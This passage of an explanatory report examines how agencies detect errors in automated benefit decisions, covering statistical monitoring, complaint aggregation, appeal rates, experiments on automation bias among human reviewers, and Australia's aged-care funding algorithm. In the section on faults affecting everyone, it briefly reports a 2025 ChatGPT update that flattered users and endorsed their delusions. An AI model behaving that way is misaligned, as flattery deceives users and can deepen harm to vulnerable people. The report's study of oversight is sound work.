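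One of their procedures also lowers the alarm threshold for every group when several show signs of change together, which helps it detect errors that affect many groups at once. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that in methods with the stricter, ordinary guarantee, the threshold can rise over time, so a fault that begins late may take a long time to detect. How the agency divides its cases probably matters more than which method it uses. A faulty payroll feed affects a few people in every office, so charts by payroll provider would show it sooner than charts by office.

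Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has used CUSUM-type charts to monitor death rates for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every acute hospital trust in England. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts by October 2016, or about 90 a year. The team set each chart to have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months. With 154 trusts, there could be up to 18,800 charts, which would produce about 19 false alarms a year. Chance alone therefore probably explains at most about a fifth of the alerts.

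The national regulator pursued 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of these cases, and said in 25% that failings might have affected patients. In half of the cases, they found problems with how staff had coded the records. However, nobody reviewed similar wards that had not triggered an alert, and a careful reader of 24 patients' notes (the typical number reviewed) may find something to improve almost anywhere. The alerts were also slow, with a median of 15 weeks between the chart crossing its threshold and the letter to the hospital, which is longer than HMRC's whole rollout.

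### Decision patterns at the US Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) looked for patterns in its judges' decisions. About 1,500 judges in 162 offices hear appeals from people refused disability benefits, and the SSA's Appeals Council can send a decision back for correction. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Council's staff used to explain errors in free text on a variety of forms, which made the errors hard to count. In the mid-2000s the SSA built an electronic form around a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. Staff used it to record, as data, each reason for sending a case back.

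Analysts could then compare hearing offices or courts using heat maps, tables in which darker cells marked more frequent errors. Where a type of error was common, they reviewed how individual judges had handled the evidence. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that skipped steps but usually still gave a correct result. The appeals office responded with online training and hundreds of changes to unclear guidance in the procedural manual.

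These records also helped the SSA build Insight, a program that checks a draft decision for about 30 possible problems before the judge issues it. For example, it compares the claimant's date of birth with any age-related rule the draft cites. Internal studies associated Insight with better decisions and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited.

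People made most of the errors in this case, but the method would work equally well for software that records which rule produced each decision. It detects problems slowly, because a case enters the data only after someone has appealed, and between 2008 and 2019 most claimants waited more than a year for a result. It also took staff time that the agency at first refused to fund. The appeals office freed up that time by raising its productivity, and eventually assigned about 6% of its staff to long-range analysis.

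## Using complaints, appeals and staff reports as warnings

Complaints often contain evidence that is missing from an agency's own data. A parent who phones HMRC to say she never moved abroad knows where she lives, whereas HMRC can only infer it from airline records. But one call proves little about the system, and the person who answers usually treats it as a separate case. New Zealand's ministry answered staff queries about the winter payment one at a time for more than three months.

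*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that combines individual reports. To use it, an agency needs to know which groups the complainants belong to and how large each group is in the population the service covers, but not how the software works.

### Comparing complaints with the population

Suppose 4% of an agency's claimants get their wages through one payroll provider. If they have no more trouble than other claimants and are just as likely to complain, about 4% of complaints should come from them. The agency chooses a factor, β, to set how much over-representation it would find alarming. If β is 2, the test looks for providers whose claimants send more than twice their expected share of complaints, or more than 8% in this case.

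The agency updates a score for every provider after each complaint. Dai, Gradu and colleagues compared three ways of scoring and got the best balance from a version of the sceptic's bet in the previous section, which starts with a separate £1 for each provider. Each bet is that the next complaint will come from that provider's customers, at odds that would be fair if those customers made exactly 8% of complaints. At the highest stake the method allows, the money grows by 92% when the bet wins and shrinks by 8% when it loses.

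The sum that triggers the alarm is multiplied by the number of groups, so with 20 providers and a 10% chance of a false alarm, it is £200 instead of £10. If a garbled file causes 40% of complaints to come from one provider's customers, the money reaches £200 after about 25 complaints, and watching 200 providers instead of 20 would add only about 11 more. If the share were only 12%, three times what it should be, reaching £200 would take more than 550 complaints even with the best fixed stake. The actual method is somewhat slower because it has to find the best stake as it goes.

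An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among complaints, which is not yet proof that it suffers more harm. The two are linked as follows:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the average. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm, again compared with the average. If the agency can assume that no group's relative reporting exceeds some number b, then for any group that the test flags:

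relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least β/b = 1.4 times as often as the average. If b were 2, the ratio would be 0.875, and the alarm would not be evidence of extra harm. The agency can't determine b from complaints alone, so it has to assume a value or estimate one from other data.

### How many reports the test needed

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. They entered the reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the American database of suspected side effects, in date order, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. With a β of 2, all three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The fastest would have raised the alarm after 34 reports, on 22 February 2021, though its limit on false alarms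 is only approximate when there are few reports. The betting version needed 61 reports (23 March) and the most cautious one 69 (28 March). Later studies of the same database confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

The researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. They plausibly suggest that doctors' case studies from early 2021 could have pointed an administrator to it, but an agency would rarely get such a precise hint. The order of the reports also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting version flagged a group by the 100th report in only about 80 of the runs.

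The second trial used mortgage applications to three large American lenders in 2019. It defined harm as being refused a loan despite having healthy finances, and it covered 115 groups by race, sex and age. No real complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about which refused applicants would complain. With a β of 1.2, the average number of reports before an alarm ranged from 60 to 2,002 across all versions and assumptions, and from 403 to 638 for the betting version. With a β of 1.8, the betting version needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports. The most cautious version raised no alarm within 40,000 reports when applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain.

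HMRC's rollout involved about 24,000 families, so a test that needs 16,000 complaints would have been useless, while one that needs a few hundred might have worked. Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later on the same data, which their method permits. But an early alarm doesn't necessarily indicate a serious problem. In the simulations, the alarm came soonest when people with poor finances complained most, and the groups it flagged in those cases were generally less badly affected.

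### What vaccine surveillance has that benefit agencies lack

VAERS has some of the same problems as a complaints line. *Venous Thromboembolism following Two Doses of COVID-19 mRNA Vaccines* lists under-reporting and the lack of a control group as weaknesses. American health authorities therefore also search medical records, which doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. The Vaccine Safety Datalink has done this using weekly data since the mid-2000s, according to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes monthly tests that compared the rates of 15 health outcomes in vaccinated children with the rates expected from earlier years. The researchers treat the tests as a quick screen and a signal as a reason for further study, because the comparison does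 little to rule out other causes.

Such systems can find very rare harms. In KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*, the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez credits American surveillance with detecting myocarditis in about 1 in 20,000 young men after one vaccine and blood clots in about 1 in 500,000 recipients of another.

A benefit agency has an exact list of everyone whose payments it suspended, while vaccine monitors know only roughly how many people had each vaccine. Dai, Gradu and colleagues, for example, had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying separate figures for age and sex. But vaccine monitors count a defined event, a diagnosis recorded by a doctor, whereas nobody knows that a suspension was wrong until someone has checked it. Vaccine monitors also report to health authorities that can investigate and change the advice to doctors, while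 an agency that counts complaints is looking for faults in its own decisions and may not want to find them.

Even an established system can lose some of its power to act. In March 2026 a federal court ruled that the US health department broke the law when it reshaped its vaccine advisory committee. The resulting injunction has kept the committee from meeting to make recommendations, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. The department also proposes to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS, which could increase reports even if vaccines have not become more dangerous.

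Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents combines people's willingness to report, the scale of use and the amount of harm per use. They estimate use and harm separately and compare each with the previous period, because a bias that stays the same largely cancels out. If one wrongly suspended person in ten complains, and complaints per suspension double, then the rate of wrong suspensions has probably doubled too. That reasoning fails if the agency has meanwhile made complaining easier or harder, for instance by leaving its phone number off the letters, as the Dutch fines agency once did.

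### Harm that few people report

Complaints understate harm to groups that are less likely to report it. By the over-representation formula, a group that reports harm half as readily as the average has to suffer 3.5 times the average harm before it sends 1.75 times its share of complaints. People who no longer read the agency's messages, like some of those Michigan accused of fraud, may not complain at all.

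Appeal figures give some idea of how many decisions go unchallenged. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions on a British disability benefit from 2021 to 2025. Health professionals assess the claimants, so these decisions aren't automated, but the statistics are unusually complete. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) and AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* provide the American figures. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers run public health cover, mainly for older people, and must approve some treatments in advance.

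| Decisions | Share appealed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| British disability benefit, first decisions | 7% of all decisions | 65% of appeals heard |
| British disability benefit, reviews of awards | 4% of all decisions | 80% of appeals heard |
| Medicare Advantage, all refusals (2024) | 11.5% of refusals | 80.7% of appeals |
| Skilled nursing homes | 18% of refusals | 95% of appeals |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 31% of refusals | 43% of appeals |
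| Long-term care hospitals | 36% of refusals | 36% of appeals |

The British shares look especially low partly because they include people who got what they asked for and had no reason to appeal.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) read the 95% as a warning about the refusals that nobody appealed. KFF, a health research organisation, offers another possible explanation, which is that insurers give in because an appeal that goes further reaches an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. The figures fit this fairly well. Insurers gave in most often on nursing homes, where a stay costs traditional Medicare about $16,000, and least often on long-term care hospitals, where it costs about $43,000.

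Appeals alone can't show which explanation is right. Of every 1,000 nursing-home refusals, patients appealed 180 and won 171. If a reversal means that the refusal was wrong, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 17%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 99%, if every one was wrong. An agency can narrow that range by re-deciding a random sample of the unappealed cases. In Michigan, a full review of unappealed fraud findings showed that they too were wrong at a very high rate, as the reversals on appeal had suggested.

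Reversal rates are more useful when an agency can break them down by contractor and type of care. The inspector general found that one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing-home requests. It refused 14% of those requests, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal. The inspector general wants the regulator to collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor, so it can find such patterns routinely. KFF does not expect such data to be available for several years.

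Errors can also go unnoticed when cases end before a hearing. DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 45% of appeals against award reviews, or about 47,000 cases. The tribunal overturned the decision in roughly 26,000. A manager who counted only tribunal defeats would miss the decisions that DWP itself had accepted were wrong.

Appeals are also slow. A claimant must first ask DWP to reconsider, which took a median of 43 days for new disability claims in April 2026, and the tribunal then takes about 37 weeks on average. The result therefore arrives about ten months after the claimant first objected, while HMRC's whole rollout lasted three months. An agency that wants an early warning should count requests for reconsideration on the day they arrive, then use the results later to check how many were justified.

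### Faults that affect everyone

If a wrong rule harms every claimant equally, each group sends its normal share of complaints and the test doesn't detect the error. The test can also miss a fault that affects most claimants. A group that makes up 60% of claimants can send at most 100% of the complaints, which is 1.67 times its share, so a test with a β of 1.75 could never flag that group.

Choosing different groups sometimes solves this. Dai, Gradu and colleagues point out that groups need not be demographic and suggest grouping by medicine batch to find manufacturing faults. An agency could group complaints by payment run, data file, rule version or letter type. In New Zealand, splitting winter payment queries by whether the person had an overdue review would have revealed almost the whole problem, while splitting them by sex or region would probably have shown little.

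The agency can also compare the total number of reports with past totals, as vaccine monitors do. Dai, Gradu and colleagues warn that this method would need a new analysis of how reports relate to harm. If a rule was wrong from the first day, its past totals are also not a sound baseline.

When a fault affects everyone, people sometimes notice it without any test. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their delusions. Users posted so many examples that OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. The examples were often funny or shocking, which helped them spread, whereas a report of $200 missing from a pensioner's account is much less likely to attract that kind of attention.

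### Turning staff queries into a count

Staff queries can arrive sooner than appeals, and they come from people who know what a normal case looks like. To count them, an agency must first decide which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out these choices for any reporting system of this kind. For a benefit, a usable record might contain the date, the office, the payment affected, what the software did, the rule or data file behind it, and a code for the problem, such as "payment stopped, client still entitled".

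Suppose such a code normally appears twice a week nationwide, and one week it appears eight times, once in each of eight offices. No office has seen anything odd. But if queries arrive independently at the usual rate, the chance of eight or more in a week is about 1 in 900, which is low enough to justify comparing the eight files.

The agency should record the problem reported in each complaint separately from the answer it gives. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a medical software project that linked each of 107 clinician comments to an investigation and coded the outcome. One code, "customer education", covered cases in which the system had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. New Zealand's ministry in effect gave that answer to every query about the winter payment. Grouping those queries by what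 had happened to the client would have shown a growing number of similar cases. They would have looked like a training problem if the ministry had filed them all under "working as intended".

Many reports come as free text, which software can help to sort. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' comments on a program that drafts notes of medical appointments. They used a language model to group comments with similar meanings, removed the groups unrelated to safety, and then grouped the rest again. The largest final group contained 72 comments about wrong or missing medication details. The first pass left 148 of the 467 comments ungrouped, and these clearly included safety problems, so an agency would still need someone to read the ungrouped comments.

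The second-largest group of comments, on sleep medicine, apparently came from one specialist who commented often, and the most active doctor in the study wrote 151 comments, almost a third of the total. An agency should therefore count how many different people report a problem as well as how many reports there are. Of the 470 doctors, 415 wrote no comments. Some may have had no trouble, but Dai, Huang and colleagues note that doctors can correct an error without reporting it. If caseworkers did the same with the software's mistakes, those mistakes would be missing from the agency's reports too.

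Some agencies already have part of the data they need to use complaints as warnings. DWP, for example, publishes quarterly counts of complaints by business area and reason. But it would need weekly counts and a code for the source of the data to detect a garbled payroll file.

### Unsolved problems

Dai, Raji and colleagues use the term "aggregated individual reporting" for collecting reports from people about their experiences of a particular system that affects them, combining those reports over time, and acting on certain results. They know of no public reporting system like this in mainstream use for AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields or from simulations.

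Nobody yet knows who would report to such a system or how much reporting would differ between groups, and the test has to assume a value for that difference, b. Few people may take part, and organised campaigns could flood the system with false reports, as already happens with online reviews. The statistical tests work on reports sorted into clear categories, but the most informative reports are often free text. Methods that combine statistical tests with free text, or that identify the relevant groups as reports come in, are still at the research stage.

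Getting anyone to act on a pattern of complaints may be harder than finding it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Researchers who analysed the complaints in aggregate found worrying trends, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed. An organisation that runs its own reporting system can fix faults directly, but it has a conflict of interest and can ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside group avoids that conflict but cannot change the software and may run out of money. An agency could reduce the risk of findings being ignored by setting and publishing in advance the number of matching reports that will oblige a named official to open the files.

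## Experiments on people who check automated decisions

An official who opens the files after a warning must be able to spot the errors in them. Many governments rely on the same ability earlier, by requiring a staff member to approve the software's results before they take effect. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, more than half of them laws or bills, and made two claims about them.

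People mostly can't do what policies that rely on them to check automated decisions expect. They accept wrong advice, reject good advice and are poor at telling the two apart. For example, police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

Green also claims that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems look safe and shifts blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who approve its results. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing defendants, partly because judges could overrule the program's predictions of who would be arrested again. Green objects that judges often overrule such predictions in harsh and racially biased ways. Experiments on reviewers can't test Green's claim about institutions, but the claim fits what happened at HMRC, where staff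 suspended Child Benefit by hand without being able to tell which families had come home.

Green thinks it is a mistake to treat frequent overrides as a sign of real oversight, as some policies do. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a reviewer reverses 100 of the 1,000 at random. The agency can report a high override rate of 10%, but on average the reviewer has corrected five errors and made 95 correct decisions wrong.

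### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest estimate of this bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

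The radiologists might have deferred just as much to a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested that possibility with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one student exercise, an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and told the rest that an AI grader had.

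When the work deserved an 8, teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 if it came from AI. The error was 14% larger with AI, or 22% larger in the paper's regression. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference. This pattern should worry a benefit agency, because an unduly harsh mark resembles a wrongful refusal. But leaving the 5 unchanged would have meant an error of 3 points, so teachers also left almost half of the error in place when the harsh mark came from a colleague. They deferred to the harsh AI even though they rated it as less fair and less competent than a colleague, as Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

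People can also absorb a machine's bias even when they often ignore its advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, either alone or with one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality. The other favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

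Participants followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI clearly preferred an applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Yet participants working alone favoured women, while those using the discriminatory system favoured men. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits what one already believes. Participants who judged teachers' performance showed no general automation bias, but they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This was true whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A reviewer with the same leanings would check a fraud flag less carefully when the person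 flagged belonged to such a minority.

People may reject an algorithm's good advice more often than they follow its bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than that.

The size of the bias seems to depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used paid online workers, or experts working outside their usual tasks, while all four of the others gave experts familiar tasks. Experiments with volunteers who have nothing at stake therefore probably exaggerate the problem. But experts can still show the bias on familiar work, as the radiologists and the Greek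 teachers did.

### When errors are rare

The radiologists got wrong advice in almost a quarter of cases, and the Greek teachers got wrong advice every time. By contrast, an officer who approves 100 results a day from software with an error rate of 0.1% sees, on average, one error every two working weeks. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people detect a signal less reliably as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it.

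*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) hints at how quickly attention can fade. The researchers gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

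Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. In an interview before the experiment, one user had said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The drop to 1 in 11 is based on six people, so its size is very uncertain. None of the experiments described here deliberately varied the machine's error rate, so they can't show how much worse a reviewer does when that rate is 0.1% rather than 20%.

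### When the machine does the routine work

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that once a machine does the routine work, the people supervising it gradually lose the practice they would need to step in when it fails. An officer who has never calculated an award by hand may not notice when one is wrong.

Skill seems to help people catch errors. In the coding experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners 17%, and the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong advice. But these comparisons are between different people, so they can't show that anyone lost skill by relying on a machine. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reported getting rusty at coding, which is weak evidence of such a loss. A proper test of Bainbridge's argument in a benefit agency would measure the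 same officers' unaided work over several years.

### Spotting a fault that many cases share

Most of this research tests whether a reviewer can catch an error in a single case. Stopping a shared error is a different task, because someone has to recognise that many cases are wrong for the same reason.

Each week, a fault in a data match makes the software propose 200 wrongful suspensions. A reviewer who sees these cases one at a time, mixed in with others, catches 60% of them, stopping 120 suspensions and letting 80 through. If nobody notices that the corrections share a cause, the fault continues, and after five weeks 400 people have wrongly lost their payments.

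Now suppose the same reviewer gets the 200 cases side by side in one table and has a 30% chance each week of recognising the common cause. If that happens, the agency cancels that week's suspensions and fixes the fault at once. Until then, all 200 go through. The expected number of wrongful suspensions over five weeks is:

200 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵) ≈ 388

A reviewer who will probably miss the fault in any given week does about as well as one who catches 60% of the individual errors. Over ten weeks, however, the first leaves about 453 errors uncorrected and the second about 800, because only recognising the fault ends it.

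The 60% figure is also an average, and the catch rate for a particular error may be much lower. In the coding experiment, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the errors that are visible in the file and none of the others, and two-thirds of all errors are visible. The average is then 60%. But the 200 cases all contain the same error, so the reviewer will catch about 180 of them if that error is visible and none if it isn't.

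Planners tend to assume a single correction rate anyway. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefit reviews, assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tests rates of 60% and 100%. With AI and ordinary reviews combined, 24 jurisdictions reach the study's target at 60% and 27 at 100%. A single rate is reasonable for scattered errors, but it could badly mislead an agency about an error shared by many cases.

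No published experiment appears to have given reviewers a batch of similar cases and tested whether they recognise a shared fault. The 30% in the example is therefore a guess, and the true figure could be 5% or 95%. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) notes that a closely related question, how people perceive an algorithm's bias between groups, still needs study.

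Vicente and Matute (2026) ran the closest test, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. In their first experiment, 175 students diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether each of 60 tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI system labelled 50 samples correctly but was wrong about all ten that had 40% dark cells. The students had shown in practice rounds that they could do the task unaided.

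Students who got no information about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of those ten samples. They misjudged only 5% of the samples with 60% dark cells, which were just as hard but which the AI labelled correctly. They also did worse on the last five of the ten than on the first five, so repetition seems to have made them more likely to follow the error. Afterwards they estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, so they apparently knew that it made mistakes and still followed some of them. The researchers didn't ask what the mistakes had in common, so we don't know how many students had noticed the pattern. The students also saw one sample at a time, and we don't know how many would have noticed it if they had seen the samples together.

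Researchers could test this directly at little expense by giving half the reviewers 200 files in an ordinary queue and the other half the same files in a table, then recording who reports a fault and how soon. The table would need a column for whatever the cases share, such as the date of the absence in HMRC's travel data. Some batches should contain no fault, because 200 similar results can all be correct. A table might even make reviewers less likely to report a fault, if they take so many matching results as confirmation.

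### What improves checking

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes limits the harm from its bad advice but does not remove it. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the ten samples, less than half the rate of students who got no information. Students who read that 80% were correct misjudged 20%, though the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, people who got a warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

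The evidence on explanations is mixed. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. For example, "high risk of living abroad" gives an officer reviewing a benefit claim nothing to check, whereas payslips or a phone call could contradict "no return flight since 3 May".

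*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on a machine if they must decide before seeing its answer. Deciding first means doing the whole job, which removes most of the saving from automation. An agency could require it for the random samples that staff re-decide, but probably not for every case.

Planting errors to test reviewers is promising, but there is little evidence for it so far. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes, but does not test, slipping known faults into reviewers' queues and tracking how many they catch, along with regular practice at doing the work unaided. If an agency planted 50 errors and staff caught 30, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 46% and 74%, which is rough but better than an assumption. Planting 20 files with the same fault would also show whether anyone reports a pattern. The agency would have to ensure that no planted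 decision reached a claimant.

Reviewers need time as well. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so we can't conclude from this that slower checking finds more defects. But *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. Spending five more minutes on each of 500 suspension letters would take an officer about 42 hours, more than a normal working week.

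Accountability may help, depending on its form. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites a similar finding. In another experiment, decision-makers checked more when they were told about the system's errors, but not when they were only told about their responsibility. A reviewer who answers to a manager may also check for the wrong things. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

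Those professionals also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The coding experiment suggests such feedback helps. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although practice may explain part of the gain. General training looks less promising, since Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

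### Short experiments and real caseloads

The Greek teachers marked one exercise, Vicente and Matute's students classified 85 samples, and the personnel and banking professionals judged 12 pairs of applicants. A benefits officer may approve that many results in a morning and continue for years. Megalokonomou told Dolan that real grading is more complex than the experiment and involves repeated use of the same AI tools. These conditions could make people more dependent on the tools or more alert to their recurring errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so a benefits agency shouldn't assume its staff will catch errors at the rate measured in radiology.

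Trials on real public caseloads are rare, and the best of them is more encouraging than most laboratory work. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In a trial of 4,681 cases, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care, but only for a randomly chosen set of families. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available but did not follow it mechanically. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores were available, even though the teams investigated no more families overall.

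Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score alone would have, though no group of families had their cases decided by the score alone. Other field studies also suggest that staff can improve on an algorithm's decisions. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors that a similar tool made. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a trial at Georgia State University in which about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information that the algorithm lacked.

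These results count against a sweeping version of Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. They don't show that staff would notice a shared fault, and the child-protection trial measured children's health, not how many wrong scores the teams caught. The teams also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew the details of the latest allegation, which the score did not use, and discussed each family together.

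## Staff who see an error but have no power to correct it

The child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills' trial could disregard the risk score, but assessors who visit older Australians to arrange help at home have had no such choice since 1 November 2025. They enter the facts into the Integrated Assessment Tool, an algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and the law forbids them to change that level even if they think it is clinically wrong. Nobody has measured how often the algorithm is wrong, so we don't know whether this is a mass error. But the records detail what happens when a government stops the staff who meet claimants from acting on their own judgement.

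### How the tool sets a funding level

Officials told a Senate inquiry that an assessment can take up to three hours if someone has complex needs, though assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). The assessor asks about health, mobility and daily life, and uses whichever of 11 clinically validated tests apply. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers of calculation. The algorithm rates what the person can do, then rates how well their existing help meets their needs, and then adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar scores.

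The Support at Home programme has eight funding levels, from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by about $5,300 to $20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

Assessors can also write notes, for instance that the daughter who does the cooking is about to move away. The algorithm ignores these notes, which only help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. An official called an assessment delegate then signs the decision. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. The delegate legally makes the decision but in practice can only judge whether the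 answers describe the person accurately.

### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the algorithm in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people being assessed. A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the data, understood that further testing would determine how far a person would keep the final say. It treated removing the human decision-maker as outside its scope.

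Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. But Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors an override. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, the department issued a manual telling assessors not to use the override to change anyone's ongoing home support level. They could still use it to recommend residential care or short-term programmes such as end-of-life care.

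The department gave two reasons. It believed that assessors had no legal power to choose another level, because the Aged Care Rules prescribe the criteria for each one, and it wanted consistent results. In its prepared answers for assessment organisations, the department said that if an assessor disagreed with a result, the older person could ask for a review within 28 days.

The override function stayed in the software. An assessor who uses it must give a reason. The department monitors its use and raises any breach of the guidance with the assessor's organisation as part of contract management.

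### What the review figures show

People made 989 requests for review in roughly the first seven months, about ten times the monthly rate in 2024–25, when they made 170 in the whole year. Liao reports the outcomes as of early June 2026.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not given | 65 |
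| Still open | 383 |

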